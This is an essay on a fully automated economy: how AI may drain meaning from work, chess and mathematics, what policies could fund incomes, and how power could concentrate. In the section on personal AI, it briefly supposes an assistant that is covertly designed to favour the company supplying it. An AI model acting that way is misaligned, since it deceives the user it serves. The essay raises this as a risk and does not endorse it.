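Someone who lost a job to a machine could keep doing the same activity unpaid. A mathematician could still prove theorems, and a baker could still bake. Whether they would want to depends partly on why they valued the activity. They may have valued it because the result was useful and depended on their own effort.

### How a machine can make a job less meaningful

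Joshua Gans's model in *Replaceable but Employed* (2026) rests on these two reasons and helps explain what is wrong with a job created to keep someone busy. In the model, the second reason weakens as soon as people know that a machine could do the task, even if no employer ever uses the machine. The job is then less attractive, so employers have to pay more to fill it.

Some invented figures show how this could cost a worker her job. A laboratory technician could earn $30 an hour in an office job that means nothing to her. Her work in the laboratory means as much to her as another $10 an hour would, so she accepts $20. In general:

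lowest wage she will accept = pay in the other job − what the meaning is worth to her

A company then demonstrates a machine that can run the same tests for $22 an hour. She now knows that patients could get their results without her, so the meaning she finds in her job is worth only $6 an hour to her. The laboratory would have to pay her $24 an hour to keep her, so it buys the machine. If she felt the same about her job as before, she would still be cheaper than the machine.

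The technician takes the office job and is no worse off, because her old job was also worth $30 to her in total. But the laboratory now pays $2 an hour more for the same tests, so the machine has made society slightly poorer. Its developer can still profit, because the laboratory would pay a fee of nearly $2 an hour on top of the running costs rather than go back to hiring a person. Gans concludes that a developer may gain by showing off a machine in public before licensing it. Improving the machine at least improves what people get, but publicizing it more only makes human work feel less worthwhile.

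Sometimes the worker bears the loss instead. If a contract fixes the technician's pay at $25, she stays, because $25 plus $6 is still more than $30. But she has lost, without compensation, $4 an hour of something she valued.

Developers may start with the most expensive labour, but in Gans's model they also have a reason to choose tasks from which a machine would remove a lot of meaning, and these can be the more meaningful, lower-paid ones. For *Are We Automating the Joy Out of Work?*, Ranjit, Zhou and colleagues (2026) asked 202 American workers about 171 tasks. Workers linked the tasks most exposed to AI with creativity, happiness and freedom, and the less exposed tasks with meeting people and building relationships. This pattern would fit Gans's model, but a simpler explanation is that today's AI happens to be good at writing and design.

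The technician in the example could demand a raise or leave because she had another job to go to. Under full automation, a machine could do the office job too, so she would have nothing to bargain with. Workers would therefore probably bear most of the loss themselves. The size of the loss depends on how many people care about making a difference. In Jacobs's survey, about a third of workers valued their job mainly for its own sake, and nearly a quarter for its social side. Someone who goes to work mostly to see her colleagues might not mind much that a machine could do her job, as long as she kept it.

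### Achievements at work

John Danaher and Sven Nyholm raised a related worry in 2021, which Scripter (2024) sets out in *The achievement gap thesis reconsidered*. They think achievement is part of what makes work meaningful, and that it depends on four things: how valuable the result is, how far the person caused it, how much effort and commitment it took, and whether the person acted voluntarily. Automation tends to lower the value of the result and the effort and commitment needed, and eventually the machine produces the result without the person. Danaher and Nyholm call the missing opportunities for achievement "achievement gaps".

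This loss differs from the one Gans describes. Suppose a surgeon operates even though a better robot is available. Her patient recovers because of what she did, and the operation required years of training, so she has achieved something by Danaher and Nyholm's criteria. By Gans's measure she has made no difference, since the patient would have recovered anyway. People could therefore avoid achievement gaps by refusing to hand over tasks, but they would still lose the knowledge that somebody needed them.

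Danaher and Nyholm also care about what people do once a machine does part of a job. A person may supervise the machine, maintain it or just follow its orders. Their example of following orders is an Amazon warehouse worker who collects goods along a route planned by an algorithm. The worker is afraid to try a different route because they could be reprimanded for being slower.

Scripter objects that this is an odd example of a threatened achievement. He shares the concern about such workers but thinks the problem is their lack of autonomy. His main objection is that the argument could mean two things. The weak version is that automation removes some opportunities for achievement, which is hardly alarming if it creates others. The strong version is that automation removes more opportunities than it creates, which requires evidence. Someone who looks after welding robots, for instance, may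 well find that work more absorbing than making the same weld thousands of times a day.

This is a good reply for the next few years, but under full automation a machine could look after the robots as well. Scripter mentions other philosophers, Sebastian Knell and Markus Rüther, who argue that full automation would even take away the point of trying. By trying, they mean serious effort to bring about something valuable, which is hard to make when, for example, you are bailing out a boat and a pump is emptying it faster than you can.

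Danaher usually answers that people can find achievement and community outside work. In *Is artificial intelligence a threat to meaningful work and living?* (2026), Scripter accepts that plenty of other sources of meaning exist but denies that they would make up for the loss. He argues that activities get much of their meaning from a person's own history. A surgeon of twenty years might join a choir and love it, but still have lost something that singing can't replace. He is especially worried about AI destroying many people's sources of meaning quickly and at the same time.

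Scripter is writing about a transition in which many people still have jobs. His argument applies most strongly to people who have already built their lives around an activity, and less to their grandchildren, who could grow attached to other things. Jacobs's survey is also somewhat reassuring, because workers who valued their job for reasons other than money were more likely to say they would volunteer or do something similar to work if they had a guaranteed income and could no longer do the job.

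Children need other people to show them what is worth doing. In his 2006 book *Radical Hope*, the philosopher Jonathan Lear described the Crow, a Native American people whose ideas of courage and honour came from hunting buffalo and fighting rival tribes. When they moved to a reservation, they could do neither. Their chief, Plenty Coups, later said of that time, "After this nothing happened." The Crow had also lost most of their land and freedom, which people in a rich society without jobs need not lose. Still, their history suggests that a whole culture can lose its sense of a good life, and that the next generation doesn't automatically gain a new one.

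### Chess and Go after the machines won

IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997, and today a free program on a phone could beat any human player.

Yet chess has become more popular. Chess.com passed 100 million members in December 2022, though that number includes people who signed up and never came back. The boom owed a lot to the pandemic and the television series *The Queen's Gambit*, but unbeatable machines didn't prevent it. They may have helped, because a beginner can now have a program explain every mistake. Go has had no comparable boom. In Japan, the number of players had been falling for decades before machines mastered the game, so machines can't have started that decline.

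People also watch more chess. Between March and August 2020, they watched about 41 million hours on the streaming site Twitch, roughly four times as much as in the previous six months. Chess programs play far better than any human and have their own championships, but few people watch them, so most viewers evidently don't come for the best possible moves. Many broadcasts show a computer's assessment of who is winning, so the audience can see a blunder before the player who made it does.

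Machines have changed how people play chess and Go. Magnus Carlsen, then the world chess champion, said in 2019 that he had been a different player since studying the games of DeepMind's program AlphaZero. In *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision-Making by Increasing Novelty* (2023), Minkyu Shin and colleagues compared 5.8 million moves made by professional Go players between 1950 and 2021 with the moves a program would have chosen. The quality of human play changed little for decades, then rose after programs overtook people in 2016. Players also made more previously unrecorded moves, and these tended to be good.

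Computers have also caused problems for chess. Top players now spend a lot of time memorising openings that a computer has worked out. Carlsen gave up his world title in 2023 because he no longer felt motivated to play the championship match. He has since promoted a form of chess that shuffles the pieces on the back row, which makes most of that memorising useless. Organisers of big tournaments also have to search players for hidden devices.

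Some players found the game had lost its point. Lee Sedol, one of the greatest Go players in history, lost to DeepMind's AlphaGo by four games to one in 2016 and retired three years later. *When does AI threaten the meaning of human activities* quotes him as saying in 2024 that the loss had felt as if "my entire world was collapsing" and that he could no longer enjoy Go. Fan Hui, a European champion who lost to AlphaGo five to nil in 2015, instead helped DeepMind test the program and said it had given him a new view of the game.

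Amodei is right that most people don't mind being worse than someone else. An ordinary club player has always known that other people are much better. But the remark doesn't cover people like Lee, who had been one of the few people in the world who could show everyone else how to play Go, a role that no rule against machines could give back to him.

An example from the philosopher Alasdair MacIntyre helps explain why nearly everyone else carried on. A child who plays chess only because an adult gives her sweets when she wins has every reason to cheat. Once she comes to enjoy the analysis and the competition, cheating would spoil what she wants. MacIntyre called rewards like these "internal goods" because people can get them only by taking part, and they remain available to human players even when a machine plays better chess.

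Games have two further advantages. Nobody outside a game depends on its result, so nobody suffers when players miss the best moves. The rules also exclude machines, so a chess team that is a player short still has to find a person. Games therefore let people keep doing activities that Bostrom thinks they can value for their own sake, and still be needed by others in a modest way. But games provide very few jobs. Of the many millions of people who play chess, only a tiny number live on their winnings.

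### Mathematics in 2026

Mathematics is a harder case, because no rule keeps machines out of research and the results matter to other people. In 2026 AI became able to solve major open problems in many areas of the subject. DeepTech's *青年数学家道心破碎，MIT数学系调研* (2026) describes the best-known example, in which Levent Alpöge, a number theorist at Anthropic, worked with the company's model Claude for about six weeks and proved the generalised Riemann hypothesis. This implies the original Riemann hypothesis, which mathematicians had been trying to prove for 167 years. A month earlier Terence Tao, one of the world's leading mathematicians, had guessed that people and AI might prove it together around 2050.

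The proof is about 17 million lines of code that a computer can check, and people have not yet had time to understand it. At almost the same time, an Italian mathematician who had worked alone on the problem for nearly 12 years hurriedly released an unfinished manuscript.

Younger mathematicians were already discouraged before that proof appeared. In late October, MIT researchers Brandenberger, Mularczyk and Woodruff published a survey of 268 people, mostly graduate students, at nearly 60 institutions. Romero (2026) gives the main results in *AI Won't Kill Math But Empty Classrooms Will*.

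| Subject | More negative answer | More positive answer |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of staying in academic mathematics | About 70% said it had fallen | 9% said it had risen |
| Motivation to do research | 77% felt less | 10% felt more |
| Getting a permanent post | 76% expected it to be harder | 7% expected it to be easier |
| Using AI for research | 55% disliked it | 31% liked it |
| AI solving the problem they were working on | 86 people would be "very unhappy" | 6 people would be "very happy" |

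The last row is close to a direct test of Gans's assumption. A mathematician who cared only about knowing the answer should be pleased to get it sooner. Many more people said they would be very unhappy, which suggests that they wanted the answer to come from them. But they might also have been unhappy if a human rival had found the answer first, so it isn't clear how much of their unhappiness is specific to machines.

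The other answers mix worries about meaning with worries about jobs. Someone who expects no permanent post may leave mathematics while still loving it. According to DeepTech, more than half of those who used AI for research disliked it, yet over 60% paid for a subscription themselves, and about 17% of all respondents spent $200 a month. DeepTech attributes this mostly to fear of falling behind in publishing. The survey also began as a questionnaire for a single department and then spread, so unhappy people may have been more likely to answer.

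In *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (2026), Tao and 24 other winners of the Fields Medal, perhaps the subject's highest honour, argued that the aim of mathematics is understanding, and that solving problems is only "a tool and proxy" for it. A solution to a famous problem used to be a sign that somebody had found a new idea, which other mathematicians then spent years discussing and simplifying until a student could learn it from a textbook. Supervisors often choose a problem because working on it will teach a student something. If companies treat famous problems as a benchmark and publish answers faster than anyone can absorb them, this process breaks down.

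Gans (2026), in *The Mathematicians are struggling*, compares mathematicians' concern to the loss of browsing in libraries. People who went to the shelves for a particular book often found something better beside it, and this stopped once they could find the book online. Mathematicians similarly discover things they weren't looking for on the way to a proof.

In *Why I didn’t sign the Fields medallists’ letter*, Gowers (2026) recalls trying, at about 11, to prove Fermat's Last Theorem, which was then unsolved. He looked at the gaps between the cubes 0, 1, 8, 27 and 64, which are 1, 7, 19 and 37. The gaps between those numbers are 6, 12 and 18, which are always 6 apart. He then found that higher powers behave the same way. For fourth powers, taking the gaps repeatedly eventually gives a constant 24, which is 4 × 3 × 2 × 1. He did not prove the theorem or find anything new to mathematics, but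 he learned a lot.

A machine that could prove any theorem would not have taken this away from him, as long as he still wanted to try. Automation can't replace understanding as it can replace solving, because nobody can understand something for you. The medallists' aim is therefore a much better basis for a life in mathematics after human-level AI than being first to an answer. It is less clear that they can keep the part of that aim that involves other people. They argue that AI's ideas would never come fully alive without mathematicians to develop them and pass them on, but human-level AI could also simplify a proof, write the textbook and teach the course.

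Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician at Google DeepMind, thinks their objections "will not age well". In *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (Proofs and Prompts, 2026), he agrees that the value of mathematics lies in understanding but points out that what counts as understanding has changed before. The classification of finite simple groups, for example, runs to thousands of pages, more than any one mathematician can fully absorb. He expects groups of mathematicians to interpret what AI produces, and doesn't think it matters that this may take a "village".

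His reply assumes that the village will have people in it, but there will be fewer to do the interpreting if young mathematicians leave because they can't find posts or no longer see the point. Romero fears that those who go will also leave nobody to encourage the students after them, though he allows that they may feel more hopeful once things settle down.

Mathematics could survive as something people learn for pleasure, as many learn the piano. It might even gain amateurs, as chess has, with a machine to answer as many questions as they ask. But the profession would probably shrink, because universities and governments pay for research partly to get the results.

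### When somebody else needs the result

Doctors can't simply set machines aside as chess players do. Suppose a machine misses one tumour in a hundred and a good radiologist misses three. A clinic that kept its machine switched off so that the radiologist could enjoy her work would miss two more tumours in every hundred. Chess players have agreed to do without the machine's moves and bear the consequences themselves, but in the clinic the consequences would fall on the patients.

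The radiologist could read each scan first and let the machine check her afterwards. *When does AI threaten the meaning of human activities* similarly advises people to produce the first draft themselves. It proposes a test in which someone hides your finished work and asks you to explain the choices you made, which you could do for an essay you wrote but not for one an AI wrote for you. The paper is more permissive about letting AI handle questions that have one right answer, such as whether a word is misspelt or a tumour is malignant. A radiologist who spent ten years learning to recognise tumours may disagree, since finding the right answer was the part she enjoyed.

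Reading the scan first would maintain her skills and satisfy her curiosity. But when she and the machine disagreed, the clinic would usually follow the machine, so her reading would rarely change a patient's treatment. She might occasionally catch something the machine had missed, but a second machine could probably do that too.

In science, people can have a useful result without understanding it. A biologist who has spent her career looking for a treatment for Alzheimer's disease would have to be very selfish to wish that a machine had not found one first. She could be delighted for the patients and still feel that her own work had come to nothing. Gans's technician lost her sense of purpose to a machine that was no better than she was, so nobody gained except perhaps its developer. The biologist's loss would be just as real, but millions of people would be better off. She could still study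 how the treatment works, which might take years but would not delay anyone's treatment.

Care is partly about getting a result and partly about who provides it. An old man needs the right dose of his medicine, and if a machine is less likely to get it wrong, his daughter should let the machine measure it. He may also want her company, which a better conversationalist could not replace. A professional carer is somewhere in between, because she has no shared past with him at first, but he may come to look forward to her visits in particular.

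How much people lose by letting a human do something therefore depends on how much worse the human is, who suffers from the difference, and whether they mind. A neighbour who gets a slightly lopsided loaf loses almost nothing, and may like it more because she knows who baked it. Most cooking, gardening, teaching of hobbies and local music is like this, so people could go on doing these things for one another long after machines did them better. A young woman who wants to save lives would have a harder time, because the better machines became at medicine, the harder it would be to justify letting her practise it.

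## Who would hold the income and the power

Like Korinek and Juelfs, the economist Wassily Leontief imagined an economy that needed only one worker, to flip the switch. Kuttner (2026), in *What Will Everyone Do for a Living?*, recalls that Leontief asked who would get the wealth in such an economy and how everyone else would make a living. If the labour share falls close to zero, people can live only on income from what they own or on money or goods they receive from others.

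Few people could live on what they own now. Trammell and Patel report in *Capital in the 22nd Century* that about a quarter of Americans have no wealth or owe more than they own, and 42% hold no shares. The poorer half of Americans have about half their wealth in housing. A house gives its owner somewhere to live, but it doesn't help produce chips or robots, so it would earn very little in an automated economy. Most people would need transfers, at least at first.

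### Paying everyone $45,000

The American economy produces roughly $90,000 per person a year. A basic income of $45,000 for everyone, children included, would take half of that. American taxes of all kinds now take only about a quarter, and they have to pay for everything else governments do. If output grew tenfold, to $900,000 a head, the same payment would take a twentieth:

share of output needed = basic income / output per person

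Output would take about 14 years to grow tenfold at the 18% annual growth in Korinek and Suh's baseline AGI scenario, compared with 116 years at 2% annual growth.

People on a cheap basic income could end up living on a twentieth of the average income and bidding for land against far richer people. A government could instead promise everyone a fixed share of output. Half the output of the larger economy would give each person $450,000 a year.

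People may also need the money before the economy has grown. On his podcast, Patel raised a "messy middle" scenario, in which AI replaces many workers but costs employers only slightly less than they did, so there is little extra wealth to share. Trammell thinks this is unlikely, because a technology that could replace so many people would probably also make the economy grow fast. Imas worries more about a slow decline. He expects governments would treat a jump in unemployment of two or three percentage points as an emergency and send out money quickly, as they did in the pandemic, but might do nothing if people gradually moved into worse-paid jobs.

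Nayebi (2025), in *An AI Capability Threshold for Rent-Funded Universal Basic Income*, derives how productive AI would have to be for its profits to fund a basic income without extra taxes or new jobs. The formula can show when the money would exist, but the profits would still belong to somebody, and voters might not want to spend them this way. The Economic Security Project, an American group that supports cash payments, reports a poll in which people preferred new jobs to cash by more than three to one as the government's response to jobs lost to AI.

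The group thinks Social Security, the American public pension, has lasted because workers feel they earned it, so it wants to present cash payments as wages that people earned in the past and never received. This might persuade a retired warehouse worker, but the case would be harder to make for someone born after the jobs had gone, who would have to claim the money on her grandparents' behalf.

AI companies have offered to pay for some of this. Anthropic says in its *Policy on the AI Exponential* that it is willing to help fund the measures it recommends, and it commits $200 million to research on public policies. *The Politics of Jobless Prosperity* argues that such offers cannot work, because people usually have to force a social contract on the powerful and because nobody yet knows what the economy will look like. That seems too strong, since a legislature could turn a voluntary offer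 into a tax. But a company can withdraw its offer at any time, so people who want a lasting claim would be wise to get it into law while employers still need them.

### Cheques, funds and shares

Jacobs and Imas (2026) evaluate eleven policies for this transition in *Economic Policy for AGI*. Both work at Google DeepMind, whose owner might have to pay for some of these policies. They judge each policy by how much agency and democratic power it gives people, how well it protects their welfare, how feasible it is, and whether it would hold up in different scenarios. The last criterion matters because nobody knows how far automation will go. Dynan, Elmendorf and Sheiner examined government budgets under four AI scenarios and also put a high value on policies that work in all of them.

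A policy can improve people's welfare while leaving them with little power. *Controlling the capital after AGI* (Trammell and Ho, 2026) compares the main proposals by how much control they give people over the machines that produce the income.

| Policy | What people receive | How they control the machines | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negative income tax | A payment that shrinks as they earn more | By voting for governments that regulate companies | A new government can cut it |
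| Basic income | The same payment for everyone | By voting, as above | A new government can cut it, and it costs a lot before output grows |
| Basic services | Free essentials such as food and housing | By voting, as above | People have less choice |
| Public fund | Dividends from shares the state owns | Through the state, which votes as a shareholder | Whoever runs the state also runs the fund |
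| Universal basic capital | Shares of their own | By voting as shareholders themselves | It takes time to pay, and somebody has to choose the shares |

*Economic Policy for AGI*, a Google DeepMind research paper with the same title as Jacobs and Imas's essay, uses an automated system of several agents to assess 24 measures and favours starting with a negative income tax. For example, if the tax guaranteed $30,000 and the payment fell by 50 cents for every dollar earned, someone who earned nothing would get $30,000, someone who earned $20,000 would get another $20,000, and someone who earned $60,000 would get nothing. The policy costs little while most people have good jobs and expands automatically if wages fall. Once nobody earned a wage, it would be much the same as a basic income.

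That makes it durable across economic scenarios, though it might not survive an election. Imas said on the podcast that it would be "really dangerous" for people who can no longer earn a living to depend on elected officials for their basic needs. Owning shares should be safer, because shareholders have property rights and would keep their dividends even if the company moved abroad.

But shares bought today would not support someone who lost her job in six months, and the government might buy the wrong ones. Patel asked what would happen if Anthropic became worthless and some robotics company took over everything. Buying a little of every company avoids having to guess, but only if investors can buy the shares. Trammell and Patel report that privately held firms had 8% of American corporate capital in 2000 and have 19% now. Trammell still thinks an ordinary investor can buy shares in most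 of the economy, and in June 2026 he expected OpenAI and Anthropic to go public before long. Anthropic did so in November, in what the Associated Press called the biggest initial public offering ever.

A government would also have to decide whether people could sell their shares. Someone who wastes her savings today can go back to work, but in an economy without wages, she and her children might never recover. Trammell and Ho therefore mention limits on selling, which would protect people from poverty by giving them less control over what they own.

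### What would be left to tax

Governments that rely on taxing wages would lose that revenue as wages disappeared. A tax on spending would last longer, but it would miss income that owners used to build more machines.

Land is easier to tax because nobody can move it abroad. Trammell and Patel put the share of world income that comes from land and other natural resources at about 5%. The $45,000 basic income would cost the same share of an economy ten times larger. So if natural resources kept their share, a government could just about pay for the basic income by taking all the income they produced. This would prevent poverty but leave the much larger fortunes in machines untouched.

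Machines are harder to tax because investors can put them somewhere else. Trammell and Patel imagine an investor with equal amounts of capital in two countries. When one country raises its tax, she puts all her profits into the other. If capital earns 5% a year, she will have twice as much in the low-tax country as in the other after about a decade. If it earns 100%, she will get there in less than a year. Robot factories would not need local workers, so she could build them almost anywhere.

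Countries would therefore have to agree on a tax. At present they can pressure a tax haven fairly easily, because its small population limits the size of its economy. An automated haven's economy would not be limited by its population, and Trammell and Patel fear that it could outgrow the countries trying to punish it.

Another option is to tax the use of AI. *Token Taxes* (Irwin, Wu and Barez, 2026) proposes charging the tax at the point of sale, so a government could collect it from customers in its own country wherever the AI company was based. But the tax would make AI more expensive for those customers, and it might miss a company that used its own models in its own factories.

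### Fortunes that no longer run out

In 2013 the economist Thomas Piketty argued that wealth tends to become more concentrated because rich people save more and earn higher returns. Trammell and Patel think he was wrong about the past but will be right about a fully automated future.

In the past, capital needed workers to make it productive. A man with two hands has little use for a third hammer, so as the rich accumulated hammers, the return on each hammer fell. Better tools also made workers more productive, which raised their wages. Together, these effects limited how much the rich could widen their lead over everyone else by saving. If robots can swing the hammers, the owner of a third hammer can buy another robot to use it, and this limit disappears.

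Suppose two families have equal fortunes that earn 20% a year. One reinvests half of its income and the other reinvests three-quarters. After 50 years the thriftier family is nine times as rich as the other. Until now, heirs have often squandered fortunes, while newcomers have made their own by working or starting companies. Once AI starts and runs the companies, Trammell and Patel expect that newcomers will have almost no way to build fortunes. A child's wealth would depend on how much her parents had and how much of it they passed on.

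Economists often measure inequality with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 if everyone has the same income and 1 if one person has all of it. The American figure, before taxes and benefits, is 0.42, and the highest recorded for any country is 0.63, in South Africa in 2014. Trammell and Patel suggest that under full automation the coefficient might settle at about 0.95, even if everyone saved at the same rate and earned the same returns.

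They recommend a worldwide tax on capital whose rate rises with wealth, with especially high taxes on large inheritances and subsidies for small ones. Redistribution would be easier in some ways than it is now, because a government would no longer have to worry about discouraging hard work, and people tend to see inherited income as less deserved than wages.

The economist Brian Albrecht doubts that labour's share would fall so far. In *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?* (2026), he argues that such a fall would require either machines that can replace people in every task or capital that grows without limit. Unlimited growth is hard to sustain if land is scarce. Fast progress also makes last year's AI equipment obsolete, so investors need high returns just to replace it. He thinks labour's share could instead settle between 30% and 50%. Workers in such an economy would still need machines to be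 productive, and a tax that discouraged investment would lower their wages.

Full automation meets Albrecht's first condition by definition, except where customers insist on a human. Most people could be poor even if the labour share stayed above zero. Albrecht's warning is more useful for the years before full automation, when a heavy tax on capital could hurt the workers it was meant to help.

In *Dos Capital*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz lists assumptions that Trammell and Patel leave unstated, including that humans still own most of the capital, that they control what happens to it, and that everyone respects property claims of any size forever. If people lost control of the machines, the richest heirs might keep no more than anyone else.

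### Countries without AI companies

For about 75 years, poor countries have on average grown faster than rich ones, because they had plenty of workers who could produce much more with modern equipment. Trammell and Patel expect this to end under full automation, when factories anywhere would need no workers. Countries' relative incomes would then stay roughly in proportion to the capital they started with. Minerals would help some countries, but less where foreigners own them. Foreigners own about half of South Africa's natural resources, for example.

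A national basic income cannot do much for a country with little to tax. The world now produces about $14,000 per person a year. Even if that grew tenfold, paying everyone $45,000 a year would take about a third of output, and much of the money would have to go from rich countries to poor ones. Rich countries give about 0.3% of their income in foreign aid.

Trammell would rather have poor countries buy shares across the AI supply chain now, through a state fund or by helping citizens invest. If returns are very high, even a small investment could grow into a large sum. He would also have these countries keep improving education in case AGI takes longer than expected.

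Imas thinks who gains from AI depends a lot on whether it turns out more like electricity or social media. Electricity companies supply everyone, but most of the benefit has gone to their customers, whereas social media companies have kept much of the profit. If freely available models stay six to nine months behind the best ones, Nigeria could have AGI within months of the United States. Imas points out that mobile banking is already more common in Nigeria than in Germany. But Nigeria would still have to buy the chips, power and robots needed to use a free model.

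In *Anton Leicht on how middle powers avoid losing everything*, Leicht, a fellow at the think tank Carnegie, worries more about power than income. A country that depends on foreign AI might have no way to refuse if the supplier wanted a military base or some of its land. He suggests that middle powers build their own leading models together, at a cost of about $500 billion over four years. France or South Korea could contribute, but the poorest countries could not and would still depend on someone else's goodwill.

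### Governments that no longer need people

"Gradual Disempowerment", a 2025 paper by Jan Kulveit and colleagues, argues that even in a rich country that pays everyone generously, people could lose control of their society without an AI rebellion or a sudden catastrophe. Companies have needed workers and customers, and states have needed taxpayers and soldiers, so both have had to give some weight to what people want. If AI can do the work, fight the wars and generate the revenue, that pressure weakens. Organisations that hand more decisions to machines may also outcompete those that keep people involved. These losses of control could reinforce one another, for instance if AI companies used their wealth to lobby for laws that further reduced people's influence.

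"The Intelligence Curse", a 2025 series of essays by Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine, compares this to the "resource curse" in some oil-rich countries. A ruler whose money comes from oil has less reason to educate his people or listen to them. "By default, capital will matter more than ever after AGI" makes a similar argument and warns of a static society with a permanent ruling caste.

History gives this some support. Trammell and Patel cite the theory that democracy spread partly because industrialisation gave economic power to large numbers of workers who could organise. Rulers have also had to rely on soldiers who could refuse to fire on a crowd, which a robot army would not do.

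The evidence from oil is mixed. The political scientist Michael Ross found in 2001 that countries more dependent on oil exports tended to be less democratic. But a 2011 study by Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo, which followed countries over long periods, did not find that growing reliance on oil made them more authoritarian. Equatorial Guinea became one of the richest countries in Africa per person after companies found large offshore fields in the 1990s, yet most of its people stayed poor under a president who had ruled since 1979. Norway was already a stable democracy when it found oil in 1969, and it uses its oil fund to help pay for public services.

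So a government that stops needing its people's taxes may neglect them, but it doesn't have to. The comparison supports the view in *Forging a New AGI Social Contract* that the outcome depends on institutions. But it is an incomplete test, because no country has yet been able to do without its people altogether. Norway still needed its people to staff its hospitals, run its companies and serve in its army.

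In the Gulf states, citizens share in the oil wealth but have little say in government. This is a reason to doubt that a prosperous future would also be a free one. Many parents might still prefer prosperity without freedom to being poor, but such a future would fail the test of control.

### What might keep people in control

Votes are the most obvious protection. Trammell and Ho point out that every developed country already supports large numbers of people whose work employers don't value much, including pensioners and disabled people. This could continue. *It's Still Easier To Imagine The End Of The World* suggests that existing democracies might last at least a while after AI replaces workers, and that a very rich society might need to share only a little to keep everyone comfortable.

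Pensioners are a limited precedent, however. Many have children who still work, and most workers expect to need a pension themselves one day. These ties would weaken if nobody worked. Payments can also shrink, even in a democracy. Alaska has paid its residents a yearly dividend from its oil fund since 1982. In 2016 the governor cut the payment by about half, to $1,022, because of a budget shortfall, and the state's supreme court upheld his decision. But Alaskans could still vote, and the dividend survived.

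Ownership might be harder to take away, especially if it is widespread before people lose their bargaining power. A government that seized ordinary people's shares would break laws that also protect billionaires, who might object. It could still seize only small shareholders' shares, as governments have confiscated the property of unpopular groups before. Shares also give people little influence if they carry no votes or if a few large owners can always outvote everyone else.

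The economists Trammell and Ho therefore consider giving citizens physical control over some machines. Each person might have a device that could shut down a particular machine, much as workers can stop production by going on strike. They admit that this sounds cartoonish and could be immensely risky. A device that lets a citizen stop a power station would also be useful to a blackmailer or a foreign army.

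People could also have their own AI, and Drago and Laine want to spread the technology widely so that individuals keep some power. A tenant might have an assistant that read every proposed housing law, told her which ones affected her and helped her organise with thousands of others. This would make it easier for people to act together, but nobody would have to listen to them, and the landlords would probably have better assistants. The tenant would also have to trust that the company supplying her assistant had not designed it to favour the company. There is hardly any evidence yet on whether personal AI would shift power towards ordinary people.

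All these protections assume that people want to stay in charge. In *Handing over humanity*, Teslo (2026) found that some people in AI have given up on human control. One employee of a large AI company told her the only future he could see after superintelligence was rule by an AI, which he hoped would be benevolent. This was not the future he preferred, but he was more afraid that everyone would die. Teslo had been in San Francisco for only three weeks, so her conversations show that some people there hold this view, but not how many.

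Teslo reads Scott Alexander as favouring something similar. In her reading, he would rather let a godlike AI choose the direction for itself and for humanity, if people were sure it was fully aligned with their interests. She doubts that anyone could establish such alignment. She also asks what democracy would mean in such a world, and when most of humanity would have agreed to it.

If a godlike AI were running everything, people could go back to making their own decisions only if it let them. Someone who trusted the AI completely might reply that people already let doctors and pilots make decisions for them, but a patient can change doctors. Voters can also replace a government that disappoints them, and a town could let an AI run its buses for a year and then go back to the old timetable.

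## Whether a good future can be described in advance

Deciding who should hold income and power after human-level AI means deciding what kind of society to have. Several well-known philosophers of the last century thought it dangerous to design a society in advance. Russell thinks it is dangerous to go without a design, and he treats the lack of an agreed description as a reason to hold off building AGI. That description may be missing because there is no good world to describe, because people are bad at describing one, or because too few have tried. His argument is much stronger in some of these cases than in others.

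### Why ideal societies sound unpleasant

Thomas More's *Utopia* (1516), which gave the genre its name, describes an island where everyone has enough to eat and works six hours a day. The islanders also dress alike, need permission to travel and keep slaves in gold chains. More may have meant some of this as a joke, but writers who were serious have also had trouble describing a society that readers would want to live in.

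In *Why Describing Utopia Goes Badly*, Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, discusses the utopia in B. F. Skinner's 1948 novel *Walden Two*. People there work about four hours a day, pick a new workplace whenever they like, and earn extra leisure by taking unpleasant jobs. They spend the rest of their time on things like music, chess and tennis. Karnofsky thinks each detail sounds better than most people's lives today. Yet when he pictures the whole, he sees fake smiles and somebody playing tennis half-heartedly while wondering what it is all for. He finds it worse still when he learns that the community raises children communally and frowns on saying thank you.

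He thinks detailed utopias sound dull because they leave out conflict and challenge, which give people satisfaction and hold many friendships together. They sound homogeneous because an author can describe only a few ways of life, each of which appeals to only a small part of the population. They also sound alien because people value many things about their present lives that they can't easily name, so they sense that something is missing.

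Karnofsky also asked several hundred people to rate short descriptions of utopias, some from books and some his own. None averaged as high as 4 out of 5. In the highest-rated one, people could do whatever they wanted as long as they didn't interfere with anyone else, and could afford whatever they wanted. A version that gave government a large role scored very low, even though most respondents were on the political left.

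The winning description barely mentions what anyone does all day. Karnofsky sees a paradox here, because a vague utopia is hard to picture and a specific one puts people off. In *Visualizing Utopia* he tries to get round it. According to a summary by icely, a LessWrong commenter, he sets out a range of utopias that starts with today's world plus a few specific changes and ends with radical ones. Familiarity may be why Krier's working year with months off sounds so pleasant, since most people have had a long holiday and can imagine a longer one.

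People's dislike of a description is also poor evidence about the world it describes. Karnofsky thinks most people a thousand years ago would have found an account of today's world horrible, although he believes today's world is probably much better than theirs. Russell tells a similar story about hunter-gatherers who hear about office work, but he uses it to suggest that their objections would have had some merit. A parent who judges a future on her child's behalf is in the same position as the hunter-gatherers, so she may reject things her child would be glad of.

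### Popper, Berlin and the danger of a blueprint

Karl Popper objected on political grounds in *The Open Society and Its Enemies* (1945). He argued that rebuilding a whole society to a plan requires a few people to hold a great deal of power, and that they will be tempted to silence anyone who complains. People have no scientific way to settle a disagreement about the ideal society, so those who insist on theirs may end up using force. If the planners change everything at once, they can't tell which change caused which result. Popper preferred "piecemeal" reform, in which a government tackles the worst evils one at a time and corrects its mistakes.

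Isaiah Berlin doubted that a perfect society was conceivable. In his 1988 lecture "The Pursuit of the Ideal", he argued that genuine values conflict, as liberty does with equality and justice with mercy, so every society has to give up some of one good to get more of another. Full automation would bring new conflicts, such as between patients' safety and a young doctor's wish to practise.

Berlin's argument is an objection to a perfect world, but Russell asks only for one that parents would want for their children, and parents accept trade-offs all the time. Popper's argument is harder to apply because it is an objection to both sides. A detailed plan for life after AGI could become an excuse for coercion. But replacing all human labour within a decade or two would change nearly everything at once, with or without a plan, and Popper warned against that too.

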